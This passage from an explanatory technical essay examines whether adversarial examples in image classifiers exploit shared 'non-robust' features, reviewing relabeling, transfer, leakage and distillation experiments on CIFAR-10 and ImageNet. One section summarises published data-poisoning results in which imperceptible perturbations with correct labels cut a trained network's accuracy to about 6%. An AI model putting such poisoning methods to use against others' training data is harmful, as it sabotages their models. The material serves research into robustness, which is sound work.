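and the noise in the score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 40² · 0.05²) = √5, or about 2.24. The score therefore has the correct sign about 91% of the time.

If x₂ is noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.1, its weight falls to 10. The average score on a clean example is then −y + y = 0, and accuracy is 50%. The next table adds a third case and a random-label version, in which half of the examples are randomly assigned their original label and stay unperturbed, while the other half move by 0.2 as before. The usefulness of x₁, by the formal definition, is 0.71 throughout.

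| Standard deviation of x₂ | Usefulness of x₂ | Shifted-label weights | Clean accuracy, shifted labels | Clean accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.89 | (−1, 40) | 91% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | (−1, 10) | 50% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | (−1, 2.5) | 25% | 69% |

With random labels, the new rule ignores x₁, and its accuracy depends only on how well x₂ predicts the label. With shifted labels, the two features work against each other, and accuracy exceeds 50% only when x₂ is more useful than x₁. The shifted-label score therefore measures the relative strength of the two kinds of feature. A low score does not mean non-robust features are absent, since x₂ alone still gives the right answer 69% of the time in the bottom row.

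Clean accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. If the attacker moves x₂ by 0.3 instead of 0.2 in the first case, the fragile feature becomes twice as strong in the relabeled data and clean accuracy rises to about 96%. The 43.7% on CIFAR-10 reflects both how predictive the non-robust features are in ordinary images and how strongly PGD added them to the training images. Deep networks also may not find the best rule, so the example explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

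### Replications

Other researchers have repeated both versions, and every result in the table below is above chance (10% for CIFAR-10, 11% for PathMNIST and 50% for PneumoniaMNIST).

| Experiment | D_rand | D_det |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.5 | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Nakkiran, CIFAR-10, L2 budget 2.5 | – | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran, CIFAR-10, L∞ budget 8/255 | – | 23.7% |
| Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 62.0% | 33.4% |
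| Mouton and colleagues, PathMNIST, L∞ budget 4/255 | 59.2% | – |
| Mouton and colleagues, PneumoniaMNIST, L∞ budget 4/255 | 81.6% | – |

On CIFAR-10, the random-label result of 2019 and its 2026 replication differ by about one percentage point, while the shifted-label results range from 23.7% to 43.7%. The two-feature example suggests that the shifted-label results vary more because they depend on the balance between two competing kinds of feature. Any change in the attack or in training that favours one kind can therefore change the score substantially.

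In Nakkiran's replication, the L∞ network followed robust features more than non-robust ones, scoring 40.4% on shifted test labels and 23.7% on correct ones. His L2 network scored 27.3% and 33.2%. In their reply to him, the proponents of the 2019 theory argue that if PGD introduced only a small amount of non-robust evidence, the new network would mostly follow the robust features, and they point out that their own network did not. By that standard, PGD added too little non-robust evidence in the L∞ run to outweigh the robust features, but enough to keep accuracy on the correct labels at more than twice chance.

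In 2026, Mouton and colleagues extended the random-label version to five collections of medical images, including tissue samples (PathMNIST) and chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST). Each new network had the same convolutional design as its source model, and the researchers kept only training images that the source model classified correctly. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across classes so that common classes don't dominate the result. The new networks performed far better than chance on all five collections and lost almost all their accuracy under attack, as one would expect if they relied on non-robust features.

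Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 raised accuracy slightly on some medical collections and lowered it by more on others. The researchers tested only one type of network, on 32-by-32-pixel images. They also did not build shifted-label sets, so it is unclear how much robust-feature leakage contributed to their results.

### Correct labels that teach the wrong classes

Nakkiran noticed that the shifted-label result implies a form of data poisoning, which means altering training data to damage the resulting model. Suppose we move every label in D_det back by one class. The perturbed dogs, previously labeled "frog", are now labeled "dog", and every other image also has its correct label. Because class names are interchangeable, the new network's predictions also move back by one class. It now predicts "deer" for ordinary dogs that it previously classified correctly.

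A network trained on imperceptibly altered images with correct labels should therefore assign 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images to the class before the correct one. By the same reasoning, it should classify 16.2% of them correctly, the same percentage as the score on shifted labels.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) carried out such attacks in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, using an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 250 PGD steps. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, classified 6.3% of clean test images correctly after training on perturbed CIFAR-10 images with correct labels, compared with 94.6% after ordinary training. It fitted 99.99% of the perturbed training images but classified only 6.2% of the unaltered versions correctly. Four other network designs scored between 6% and 11%.

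The researchers tested whether any perturbation of this size would have had the same effect. Training on images with random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.5%, and training on perturbations computed on a robust source model left it at 81.8%. When they instead assigned each original class a fixed target class, the new network's errors followed the same pairs as the attack. For example, if the attack had perturbed dogs toward "cat", the network classified ordinary cats as dogs.

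Fixed targets mattered more on the full ImageNet dataset. Targeted perturbations cut accuracy there from 66.6% to 1.5%, while untargeted ones cut it only to 36.6%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks push many images into a few wrong classes, so the added patterns do little to distinguish one label from another and the new network does not learn to use them.

Low accuracy alone would not establish that the perturbations contain features of other classes, because some methods of making images useless for training add artificial patterns that encode the label. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) tests one such method by placing perturbations from the training set on randomly chosen test images. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered data gave the label that matched the perturbation 96.4% of the time, but classified only 22.4% of unaltered training images correctly. It had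 learned artificial patterns that are of little use for classifying ordinary images. In the experiments of Fowl and colleagues, however, the network's errors on unaltered images matched the attacker's choices, so it must have been responding to patterns that ordinary images contain.

Fowl and colleagues relabeled each perturbed CIFAR-10 image with the wrong class that the source model assigned to it, which raised the accuracy of a new ResNet-18 trained on the images from 6.3% to 79.0%. A new network can copy the source model's decision boundaries even from unrelated images. To test whether this explained the result, they had the source model assign CIFAR-10 classes to photographs of house numbers and trained new networks on the labeled photographs. These networks scored between 30% and 41% on CIFAR-10, compared with 74% to 79% for the same designs trained on the relabeled adversarial images.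 Copying can therefore produce accuracy well above chance, but much lower than training on the adversarial images did.

The number of PGD steps had a large effect on the poisoning. With correct labels, a ResNet-18 scored 16.5% when the attack used 50 steps and 6.3% when it used 250. Nakkiran's replications used 10 steps, which may partly explain why non-robust features fared worse in them.

Adversarial training on the poisoned images restored accuracy to 83.0%, as expected if the poison works through features that such training suppresses. Leaving a tenth of the training images clean also undid most of the damage, raising accuracy to 85.3%, slightly above the 82.3% from training on that tenth alone. The attacker must therefore control nearly all the training data.

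Fowl and colleagues also removed every photograph of a cat from a relabeled set in which each class had a fixed target. A new network trained on the remaining images recognized ordinary cats, even though the only images labeled "cat" were perturbed planes. The perturbed cats had been the only images labeled "frog", so removing them left no images with that label. The network tended to classify ordinary frogs as trucks, the label that perturbed frogs had in training. It had evidently also learned what frogs look like, and it relied on their appearance when it had no label for their non-robust features.

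## Do the perturbations that transfer also teach new networks?

A perturbation could produce both transfer and the relabeling result for unrelated reasons. One pattern in it might cause the transfer because both networks respond to it, even though it doesn't predict the class, while a different pattern predicts the class and teaches new networks. On the shared-feature account, the same patterns do both, so perturbations that transfer better should also teach better, and those that don't transfer should teach little or nothing.

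Adding a third number to the earlier two-feature example shows how closely a perturbation's ability to transfer should track its ability to teach new networks. The robust feature x₁ has mean y and standard deviation 1, and the fragile feature x₂ has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05. The new number x₃ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, so it is useless for predicting the label. Network B scores an example as x₁ + 40x₂, while network A happens to have learned x₁ + 40x₂ + 60x₃. An attacker who wants to fool A has an L2 budget of 0.2 to divide between x₂ and x₃. A new network then learns the best linear rule from the perturbed examples with swapped labels.

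| Shift in x₂ | Shift in x₃ | Fools A | Transfers to B | Clean accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 79% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.12 | 0.16 | 99% | 46% | 48% |
| 0 | 0.20 | 97% | 1% | 14% |

All three attacks usually fool A, but transfer and clean accuracy depend on how much of the budget goes to x₂, the feature that A and B share. In the last row, the new network learns to use x₃, which carries no information in ordinary examples, and it associates x₁ and x₂ with the opposite labels.

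The shared-feature account would lose support if new networks learned nothing about ordinary images from perturbations that reliably transfer with their target class, or if they learned well from perturbations that do not transfer.

### A comparison of five architectures

Ilyas and colleagues looked for this link in five network architectures, using a standard ResNet-50 as the source model throughout. For each architecture, they measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred to a standard model. They also trained a network of the same architecture on the shifted-label set and measured its accuracy on the clean test set. The attacks transferred more often to the architectures that learned more from the relabeled images.

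A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, asked what "transfer success rate" meant in this comparison (NeurIPS, 2019). The main version counted any misclassification as a success, so it measured untargeted transfer. At Nakkiran's suggestion, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, counting only outputs that matched the target class, and found the same relationship. The targeted version is more relevant here because general image damage can cause untargeted transfer.

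With only five architectures, two unrelated rankings would agree exactly about once in 120 tries, and would agree either exactly or with one swap of neighbours about once in 24. A correlation across five points has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. All five points also share one source model, a ResNet-50, so a peculiarity of that model would affect all of them.

A larger problem is that some architectures resemble the source more than others. Suppose the perturbations contain a useless pattern that causes transfer and a separate, useful pattern that teaches. A network built much like a ResNet-50 would probably respond more strongly to both patterns. It would then score high on transfer and on relabeled accuracy, and a very different network would score low on both, even though a different pattern produced each score. The two scores could also rise together if architectures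 that learn well from any training set are easier to attack by transfer.

The comparison is therefore consistent with the idea that networks share non-robust features, but it doesn't show that the patterns that transfer are the ones new networks learn from. A stronger test keeps the architecture fixed and changes the perturbations.

### An attack that fools only one network

Nakkiran designed such a test. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the source model, and then ten more from new random starting weights. His attack looks for a change that makes the source model output the target class while the other ten keep outputting the true class. It minimises

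L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where f is the source model, the fᵢ are the ten other networks, t is the target class and y is the true one. The first term alone is ordinary targeted PGD. The second has little effect at first, because the ten networks already classify most images correctly and confidently. Once the perturbation starts to push them toward the target class, their loss on the true class rises and its gradient pushes back.

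He explains the idea with an image of a dog perturbed toward "plane". Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so the source model's gradient may make the image slightly bluer. Other networks also associate blue with planes, so their gradients oppose this part of the change. The remaining perturbation affects the source model but not the others. In the three-number example, this attack would change x₃.

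Nakkiran ran both attacks with the same budgets and number of steps as in his replications of the relabeling experiment. He tested transfer on a newly trained ResNet-18 not used in the attack, and counted a transfer as successful only when this network output the target class. He then built shifted-label datasets with each attack and trained new networks on them.

| Attack | Fools the source | Targeted transfer | Clean accuracy after relabeled training | Accuracy on shifted test labels |
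|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fooled the source network almost as often as PGD did, but its transfer rate was only 0.8%, close to what unperturbed images would produce. An ordinary ResNet-18 misclassifies about 5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, so if those errors were spread evenly among the nine wrong classes, it would output any given one about 0.6% of the time. The low transfer rate is a finding in itself because the attack was only designed to avoid fooling the ten networks it was given, and its perturbations could still have fooled others.

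As transfer collapsed, so did the perturbations' ability to teach new networks. Networks trained on the new examples classified fewer than 3% of ordinary images correctly, below the 10% expected by chance, because they had mostly learned to label each class as the next one. Both attacks used the same architecture and budget within each norm, so this result avoids the main weakness of the five-architecture comparison, where transfer and teaching might have varied together because some architectures resembled the source.

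The two PGD rows also fit the prediction, since the L2 attack transferred more often and new networks learned more from its perturbations. That comparison is less clean because the L2 attack was also larger. Its budget was 2.5, while an L∞ change of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image.

### "Bugs" and the reply

Nakkiran concluded that some adversarial examples are "just bugs", meaning faults of a particular classifier that reflect no property of the data. In his view, standard PGD finds adversarial examples that exploit features, but an attacker who searches for bugs can find many. He presented this as a correction to a common reading of the 2019 paper, that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

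In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that. Earlier theoretical research had shown that adversarial examples can arise in other ways, such as from overfitting to a finite sample. Their claim is that useful non-robust features exist and account for at least part of the problem, so fixing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable. They also think the experiment supports their explanation of transfer, because an attack designed not to transfer also failed to teach new networks. They added the new set to their plot of the five architectures and report that it "fits neatly onto the trendline".

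The two sides disagree about little here. Nakkiran's examples refute the view that fooling a network requires altering a useful feature, but they don't weaken the argument from targeted transfer, which concerns only perturbations that work on a second network. If anything, they provide a necessary contrast, because a relabeling experiment that succeeded with every perturbation could not show which property mattered.

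The trendline adds less evidence than the experiment itself. The original five points vary the architecture and keep the source model and budget fixed, while the sixth comes from a different source model and another attack. The sixth point also lies far from the rest, so it has a large influence on any line fitted through all six. The agreement shows that both measures are low together, but it cannot establish a numerical relationship between them.

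### Does the attack add evidence for the true class?

The attack can lower the second term in Nakkiran's loss by removing evidence for "plane" that the ten networks would detect, or by leaving that evidence in place and adding enough evidence for "dog" to outweigh it. Either change stops transfer. But if the attack adds evidence for "dog", the true class, that evidence may partly explain the low relabeled accuracy.

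The shifted-label set is especially sensitive to added evidence for the true class. Every perturbed dog in it has the label "frog", so extra evidence for "dog" trains the new network to associate dog features with "frog". In the three-number example, an attacker who moves x₂ by 0.05 toward the true class and uses the rest of the budget on x₃ still fools A 89% of the time, but the attack almost never transfers to B. The new network's clean accuracy is then 8%, compared with 14% when the attacker leaves x₂ alone, even though neither attack adds target-class evidence to x₂.

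Nakkiran's scores on shifted test labels rose from 40.4% to 75.9% and from 27.3% to 70.8%, which fits both possibilities. Removing the evidence for "frog" leaves an ordinary dog labeled "frog", and adding evidence for "dog" strengthens the same association. A network trained on unaltered images with shifted labels would score about 95% on this test, since only the names of the classes would differ. The perturbations therefore still interfered somewhat with the shifted rule, possibly because the new networks relied partly on patterns specific to the source model, which ordinary test images lack.

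Random labels give a better test. If the attacker draws the target class at random, added evidence for "dog" appears equally often under every label, so it makes the training data noisier but does not teach a wrong rule. If the images still contained evidence for the target class, a new network could learn from it.

Crawford and colleagues ran this version in their 2026 replication on CIFAR-10.

| Attack used to build the set | Clean accuracy, random labels | Clean accuracy, shifted labels |
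|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The 11.3% is barely above chance, so the attack removed nearly all the target-class evidence that a new network could use, whether or not it also added evidence for the true class. Added evidence may partly explain the very low shifted-label scores, but it can't easily explain the random-label score.

Nakkiran also mentions an alternative that subtracts the ten networks' average gradient toward the target class and gives no reward for the true class. It worked well at small perturbation budgets, but he used the first version because it behaved better at larger ones. A relabeling experiment with the alternative would show more directly the effect of removing target evidence alone.

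### How many adversarial examples are model-specific?

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can deliberately create model-specific examples. Crawford and colleagues asked how often ordinary PGD produces them. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and used their test to compare how four other networks respond to an image before and after the attack. These networks differed from the ResNet-50 only in their starting weights.

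The researchers measured the change in the four networks' average prediction with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two lists of probabilities p and q. With m as the average of the two lists, the distance is

JS(p, q) = √(½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m))

It is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they diverge. Networks differ in how confident their predictions are, so the researchers divided this distance by the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved:

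JSΔ = JS(F(x), F(x′)) / ρ(y, t)

Here F is the average prediction of the four networks, and ρ(y, t) is the average distance between an unaltered image from the true class y and one from the adversarial class t. A value of 1 means that F differs as much between the original dog and the altered dog as it does between an ordinary dog and an ordinary plane. A value near 0 means that the attack barely changed F.

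Suppose the four networks give an ordinary image of a dog a 98% probability of "dog" and 2% of "plane", and the reverse for an ordinary image of a plane. JSΔ is about 0.08 if an attack lowers the probability of "dog" to 95%, and about 0.55 if the attack lowers it to 50%.

The next table gives the share of successful examples below each of three possible cut-offs. The attack took 100 steps toward a target class, and the network's accuracy on unaltered images was 94.1%.

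| L∞ budget | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with JSΔ below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Share with JSΔ below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Share with JSΔ below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Network's accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

At the smallest budget, between a quarter and two thirds of the successful examples were model-specific, depending on the cut-off, and at 8/255 almost none were. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a feature, and that PGD tends to alter features once the budget is large enough. They found a similar decline on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the share below 0.10 fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. For a robust model trained on CIFAR-10, the share was still 24.5% at 16/255 and fell to 3.5% at 32/255.

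These are shares of successful attacks, and the number of successful attacks also changes with the budget. At 1/255, the attack lowered the network's accuracy by about 28 percentage points, so examples that were model-specific under the 0.10 cut-off made up roughly 18% of all test images. At 3/255, they made up roughly 36%, so their number rose before it fell as the budget increased.

Model-specific examples can still be common when their share is low. Every change permitted at 1/255 is also permitted at 8/255, so the model-specific examples from the smaller budget all still exist, but PGD tends to find others. At the same L∞ budget of 8/255, Nakkiran's attack found non-transferring examples for 98.6% of images. The table shows what PGD finds, which is the right quantity for explaining why PGD examples transfer but a poor estimate of how many weaknesses a network has.

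JSΔ also ignores the direction of the change, which limits its use for studying targeted transfer. If an attack toward "plane" makes the four networks output "cat", JSΔ can be large even though the target class did not transfer. It can also be large if the attack only weakens the evidence for "dog" and leaves the networks undecided. JSΔ is therefore closer to a measure of untargeted transfer. This may partly explain why nearly all examples at 8/255 counted as altering features, while only 52.1% of Nakkiran's PGD examples at that budget transferred with their target class. However, the two experiments also differed in architecture and number of steps.

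### Is it circular to measure features by transfer?

Crawford and colleagues assume that networks trained from different starting weights learn similar decision boundaries because they use the same predictive features of the data. If this assumption defines what it means to use a feature, then the claim that perturbations transfer when they alter these features is true by definition and does not explain why they transfer.

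The assumption can fail in two ways. The four other networks had the same architecture, training data and training procedure as the source, so they could share a useless bias, and JSΔ would misclassify an attack on that bias as an attack on a data feature. If only the source had learned a useful pattern, JSΔ would misclassify an attack on it as a bug. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption may not hold where performance varies a lot between training runs. They also expect the two kinds of example to lie on a spectrum, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary.

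To avoid circularity, the measure has to predict something other than agreement between networks. Relabeled training provides such a check because it tests the new network on ordinary images. A useless shared bias could make an attack transfer, but a network could not learn to recognise unaltered dogs from it. The low scores with Nakkiran's attack therefore support the assumption, but only in the extreme case where an attacker deliberately suppresses transfer. A more demanding test would take ordinary PGD examples at one budget, sort them by JSΔ, and train separate networks on the high and low groups.

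A second check involves only the source model. Crawford and colleagues had trained it with data augmentation, which randomly flips, crops and slightly rotates the training images and varies their colour. This favours features that survive such changes. If an attack alters a learned feature, the attack's effect should usually survive them too. The researchers made ordinary PGD examples and non-transferring examples at a budget of 16/255, applied the same random changes to both, and recorded the source model's predictions.

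| Type of example | Target class before | Target class after | True class after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 100.0% | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Non-transferring | 98.1% | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The contrast is large, and the measurement uses only one network. It suggests that non-transferring examples depend on an exact arrangement of pixel values that a slight crop or rotation destroys. But a pattern can be stable under augmentation without being predictive. The non-transferring attack may also leave the source less confident in the target class, because it has to meet conditions on several networks at once. Any disturbance would then be more likely to restore the original prediction. Comparing examples on which the source was equally confident would address this.

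A third check changes how the network is trained. Crawford and colleagues found that the source model's loss rises steeply around model-specific examples and more gently around the others. They then trained a network with sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, the share of successful examples with JSΔ below 0.01 fell from 23.1% to 0.5%. The average L2 change needed to alter a data feature stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for a robust model. This is evidence of two distinct weaknesses, because the training removed most examples of one kind and left the other kind where it was. This check is less independent than the other two, because the researchers used the other networks both to sort the examples and to find the smallest feature-altering change.

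Taken together, the checks make JSΔ a reasonable indicator of whether a perturbation alters something that networks learn from the data.

### Perturbations that work on many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's answer on a large share of images, while an ordinary adversarial perturbation is made for one image. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found that universal perturbations teach new networks much less than ordinary ones do, even though they seem to contain something general about the target class. This makes them a possible exception to the link between transfer and teaching.

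The researchers computed a universal perturbation by minimising the average loss on the target class over a base set of images:

minimise the average of L(x + δ, t) over images x, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A universal perturbation applies the same change δ to every image. Most of the experiments used ten balanced groups of ImageNet classes. When magnified, the universal perturbations showed recognisable parts of the target class, such as a bird's head or a car's outline, whereas ordinary perturbations looked like noise. The patches that people could recognise most easily also fooled the network most effectively.

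Universal perturbations also remained effective when the researchers shifted them across the image. Ordinary perturbations were no more effective than chance once shifted by more than eight pixels while the image stayed in place. This does not conflict with the augmentation test, because there the image and its perturbation move together.

Park and colleagues built random-label datasets with each kind of perturbation and trained new ResNet-18s on them to compare how much the networks learned from each. Chance accuracy is 10% in every row.

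| Images and budget | Ordinary perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet groups, L2 budget 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet groups, L∞ budget 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Universal perturbations, which taught new networks less than ordinary ones did, also transferred less often, as the shared-feature account predicts. Equal transfer would have contradicted the account. The researchers tested both kinds on a second ResNet-18 and on a VGG16, an older convolutional design. They used only images on which the attack had fooled the source model, and counted only outputs that matched the target class. Ordinary perturbations transferred more often to both models for every target class.

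Park and colleagues' result is in one respect better evidence than Nakkiran's experiment, because his attack deliberately suppressed transfer, using a loss that might have added evidence for the true class. Park and colleagues required only that one perturbation work on many images, and both measures fell even though they weren't trying to lower either.

Robust-feature leakage could account for part of what networks learn from universal perturbations. At the L∞ budget, clean accuracy was 26.5% with random labels and 19.1% with shifted labels, which make robust features point to the wrong class. Robust features therefore probably contributed something, but accuracy was still nearly twice chance when they were misleading. A robust model also did not respond to magnified universal perturbations made on a standard model, at any strength tested, so it evidently does not rely on the faint bird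 heads that people can see in these patterns.

The perturbations taught new networks less as the base set grew. Accuracy was 74.5% with one image, between 57% and 61% with two to eight, 34.3% with sixteen and 19.1% with 256. Perturbations computed on pairs reached only 57.1%, while ordinary perturbations with a budget of 3 reached 76.6%, slightly more than those with a budget of 6. This counts against one explanation the researchers considered, that images in a base set divide the budget, so that a pair with a budget of 6 would resemble two single images with a budget of 3 each.

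Two other explanations are a lack of variety and weaker attacks. Universal perturbations for the same target class look much alike, so a new network sees few examples of what distinguishes a class. Using more of them raised accuracy only marginally, but this doesn't rule out the first explanation, since more perturbations would add little variety if they all contain nearly the same pattern. Universal perturbations also fool the source network on only some images. The researchers discarded the failures, but the remaining successes may have pushed the source network less firmly toward the target class. A weaker push could reduce both how well the perturbations transfer and how well they teach, even if different patterns were responsible for each.

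## Can the relabeling result be explained without non-robust features?

Transfer alone cannot show that a pattern predicts the class in ordinary images, so the case for shared non-robust features depends heavily on the relabeling experiment. Critics have proposed other ways a network could learn to classify ordinary images from relabeled adversarial examples. The attack might leave faint traces of visible class features in each image, or the new network might copy the source model, whose predictions became the labels. A geometric account attributes the result to the shape of the decision boundary near natural images.

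### Robust-feature leakage

Robust-feature leakage is the possibility that new networks learn from the slight shifts that an attack causes in visible features.

In the earlier example of a feature equal to 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, an attack with random labels moves the feature by 0.1 toward the label, so images labeled "cat" average 0.2 more than images labeled "dog". With 25,000 images per label, this difference has a sampling error of about 0.009, so a classifier can easily detect it. The rule "higher values mean cat" matches only half of the training labels, because the feature's sign still depends on the animal in the image. But the same rule is always right on ordinary images, so a very weak correlation in the training set can produce high accuracy on the clean test set.

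Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a classifier could learn from the relabeled sets using only robust features. His features were the ten class scores of a robust linear classifier he trained on CIFAR-10. Each score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so he could calculate the worst possible effect of an attack exactly instead of estimating it with PGD.

The formal definition of a robust feature covers only two classes, so Goh proposed two ways to extend it to ten. Under the first, a feature is robust if, for at least one class, no L2 change of up to 0.25 per image makes it misleading on average. Under the second, a feature is robust if it comes from a model that keeps the same prediction under all such changes for at least 80% of test images. His ten features passed both tests.

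He then trained another linear classifier on each relabeled set, using only the ten scores as inputs, and tested it on ordinary images. Its accuracy was 23.5% after training on the random-label set and 6.81% after training on the shifted-label set, compared with 10% for chance.

The 23.5% is only a lower bound on the accuracy a classifier could reach by learning from robust features. Ten weighted sums of pixels capture little of what makes an image look like a dog. A robust deep network responds to visible patterns that no weighted sum can express, and if the attack shifts those patterns too, a classifier that used them could score higher. Goh calls the bound weak for this reason.

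His tests also use a radius of 0.25, half the budget of the attack that produced the relabeled sets. A change of 0.5 could reverse a feature that passes at 0.25, so part of the 23.5% might come from features that are non-robust at the larger budget. The shifted-label score suggests that this was not the main effect. If the attack had reversed most of these features, they would also have pointed to the right class in the shifted-label set, and the classifier would have scored above chance.

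The 25.2% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues obtained from random labels with a robust source model roughly indicates how large leakage could be, because that attack had to change mostly robust features. An attack on a standard source model also changes many other patterns, so it should leak less. Leakage would then leave most of the 63.3% accuracy from the original random-label set unexplained. The 25.2% is not a strict upper limit on leakage, because accuracy with the robust source model had been higher earlier in training.

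### Which total should the 23.5% be compared with?

Goh describes the leakage as 23.5% "out of 88%", but the right comparison is 63.3%, which the latest version of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues reports for the random-label set on CIFAR-10. The figure for Restricted ImageNet is 87.9%. Goh's experiment used CIFAR-10, and his 44% total for the shifted-label set matches the paper's CIFAR-10 figure of 43.7%.

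Goh does not explain the 88%. He may have mistakenly taken the Restricted ImageNet figure, or the 87.7% from the companion CIFAR-10 experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues copied all of one image's features into another.

The correction makes leakage look more important. The linear classifier's lead over chance is about a quarter of the deep network's if the network's accuracy is 63.3%, and about a sixth if it is 88%. Neither fraction measures how much of the network's accuracy is due to leakage, since non-robust features might have been enough to classify the same test images correctly.

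### Why shifted labels rule out leakage

With random labels, a classifier can compare deer labeled "dog" with deer labeled "truck", which look very slightly less like dogs. With shifted labels, every deer is labeled "dog", so there are no deer with other labels for comparison, and a classifier that relied on visible features would learn the wrong rule.

A classifier restricted to robust features should learn this wrong rule and score below chance. Goh's did, scoring 6.81% where chance is 10%. That gap is much larger than the sampling error, which is about 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 test images. His features were simple, but this does not weaken the result, because better robust features would make the wrong rule easier to learn.

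Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7% accuracy that the deep network reached with shifted labels. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agree that leakage can occur with random labels and say this concern was one of their main reasons for building the shifted-label set.

Leakage is thus a serious objection to experiments that use only random labels, but it cannot explain the shifted-label result.

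### Learning from a model's errors

Distillation means training a new model to imitate an existing one, usually with the existing model's outputs as labels. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the relabeling experiment is an indirect form of distillation. The source model assigns the target class to each adversarial example, so the labels contain information about the source model. A new network might recover that model's behaviour from the labels even if every label looks wrong to a person.

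Wallace first showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, after which it classified 62.5% of the training images correctly. He then labeled all 50,000 training images with the network's predictions and discarded those it had classified correctly, which left 18,768 images, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on them for 50 passes classified 49.7% of the ordinary test images correctly.

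Wallace then trained a small convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits in MNIST and ran it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing. The network assigned a digit to every garment, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these images and labels classified 91.04% of MNIST test digits correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when he adjusted the clothing images to match MNIST's average brightness and contrast.

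His last example is small enough to plot. He placed 32 points at random in a square, randomly assigned each to one of two classes, and trained a small network until it classified all 32 correctly. He then moved the points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate so that the network's classifications changed, and trained a second network on the moved points with the changed labels.

| What the new network trained on | Source model's accuracy | New network's accuracy |
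|---|---|---|
| Unaltered CIFAR-10 images that the source misclassified | 63.1% | 49.7% |
| Clothing images labeled with digits | 99.1% | 91.04% |
| The same clothing images, rescaled | 99.1% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial versions of random points | 32 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

Wallace concludes that perturbations are not necessary for learning from incorrect labels. Engstrom and colleagues explain his first result with the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs. If it labels a horse on grass "frog", a new network can learn the same association from the error, and the association is correct for many real frogs. Features that the first network ignored would instead make the new network less accurate. For example, horses with a distinctive shape appear in the set only under labels other than "horse", so the new network may learn to count that shape as evidence against "horse".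 This could partly explain why the new network was less accurate than the first.

A green background is a visible feature that a small perturbation may not be able to remove. Wallace's first experiment shows that a network can learn from errors, but not that what it learns involves non-robust features. In the shifted-label set, however, the source model would usually label a deer "deer" without the perturbation, so whatever the new network copies about the label "dog" must come from the perturbation.

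The 32-point example is a pure case of copying. Its labels are random, so a point's position cannot predict the label of a new point. The second network still recovered 23 of the original labels, and random guessing would do at least that well only about 1% of the time. But Wallace tested it on the same points that the first network had memorised. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on images that neither the source model nor the new network had trained on, where copying memorised labels would not help.

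### The reply to the distillation objection

Engstrom and colleagues distinguish copying weights from copying features. They argue that the relabeled sets cannot be transmitting the source model's weights, because networks with different architectures also learned from them. A weight in a ResNet-50 has no counterpart in a network with different layers. That leaves copying features, which they say is exactly their hypothesis. They compare it to ordinary training, in which a network learns features from the people who labeled the images.

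The argument from architectures rules out only a narrow version of the objection. A network can reproduce another's outputs without having the same weights, and Wallace claimed only that the new model was functionally similar to the original. Networks with several different architectures also copied a source model's behaviour in the house-number experiment by Fowl and colleagues.

Engstrom and colleagues also argue that a training set contains too few labels to specify a deep network. They rely on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Specifying one classifier from a family takes at least that many labeled points. A linear classifier needs only about as many points as it has inputs, but the VC dimension of a deep network can exceed the number of images in its training set. They also cite Milli and colleagues, who could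 not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.

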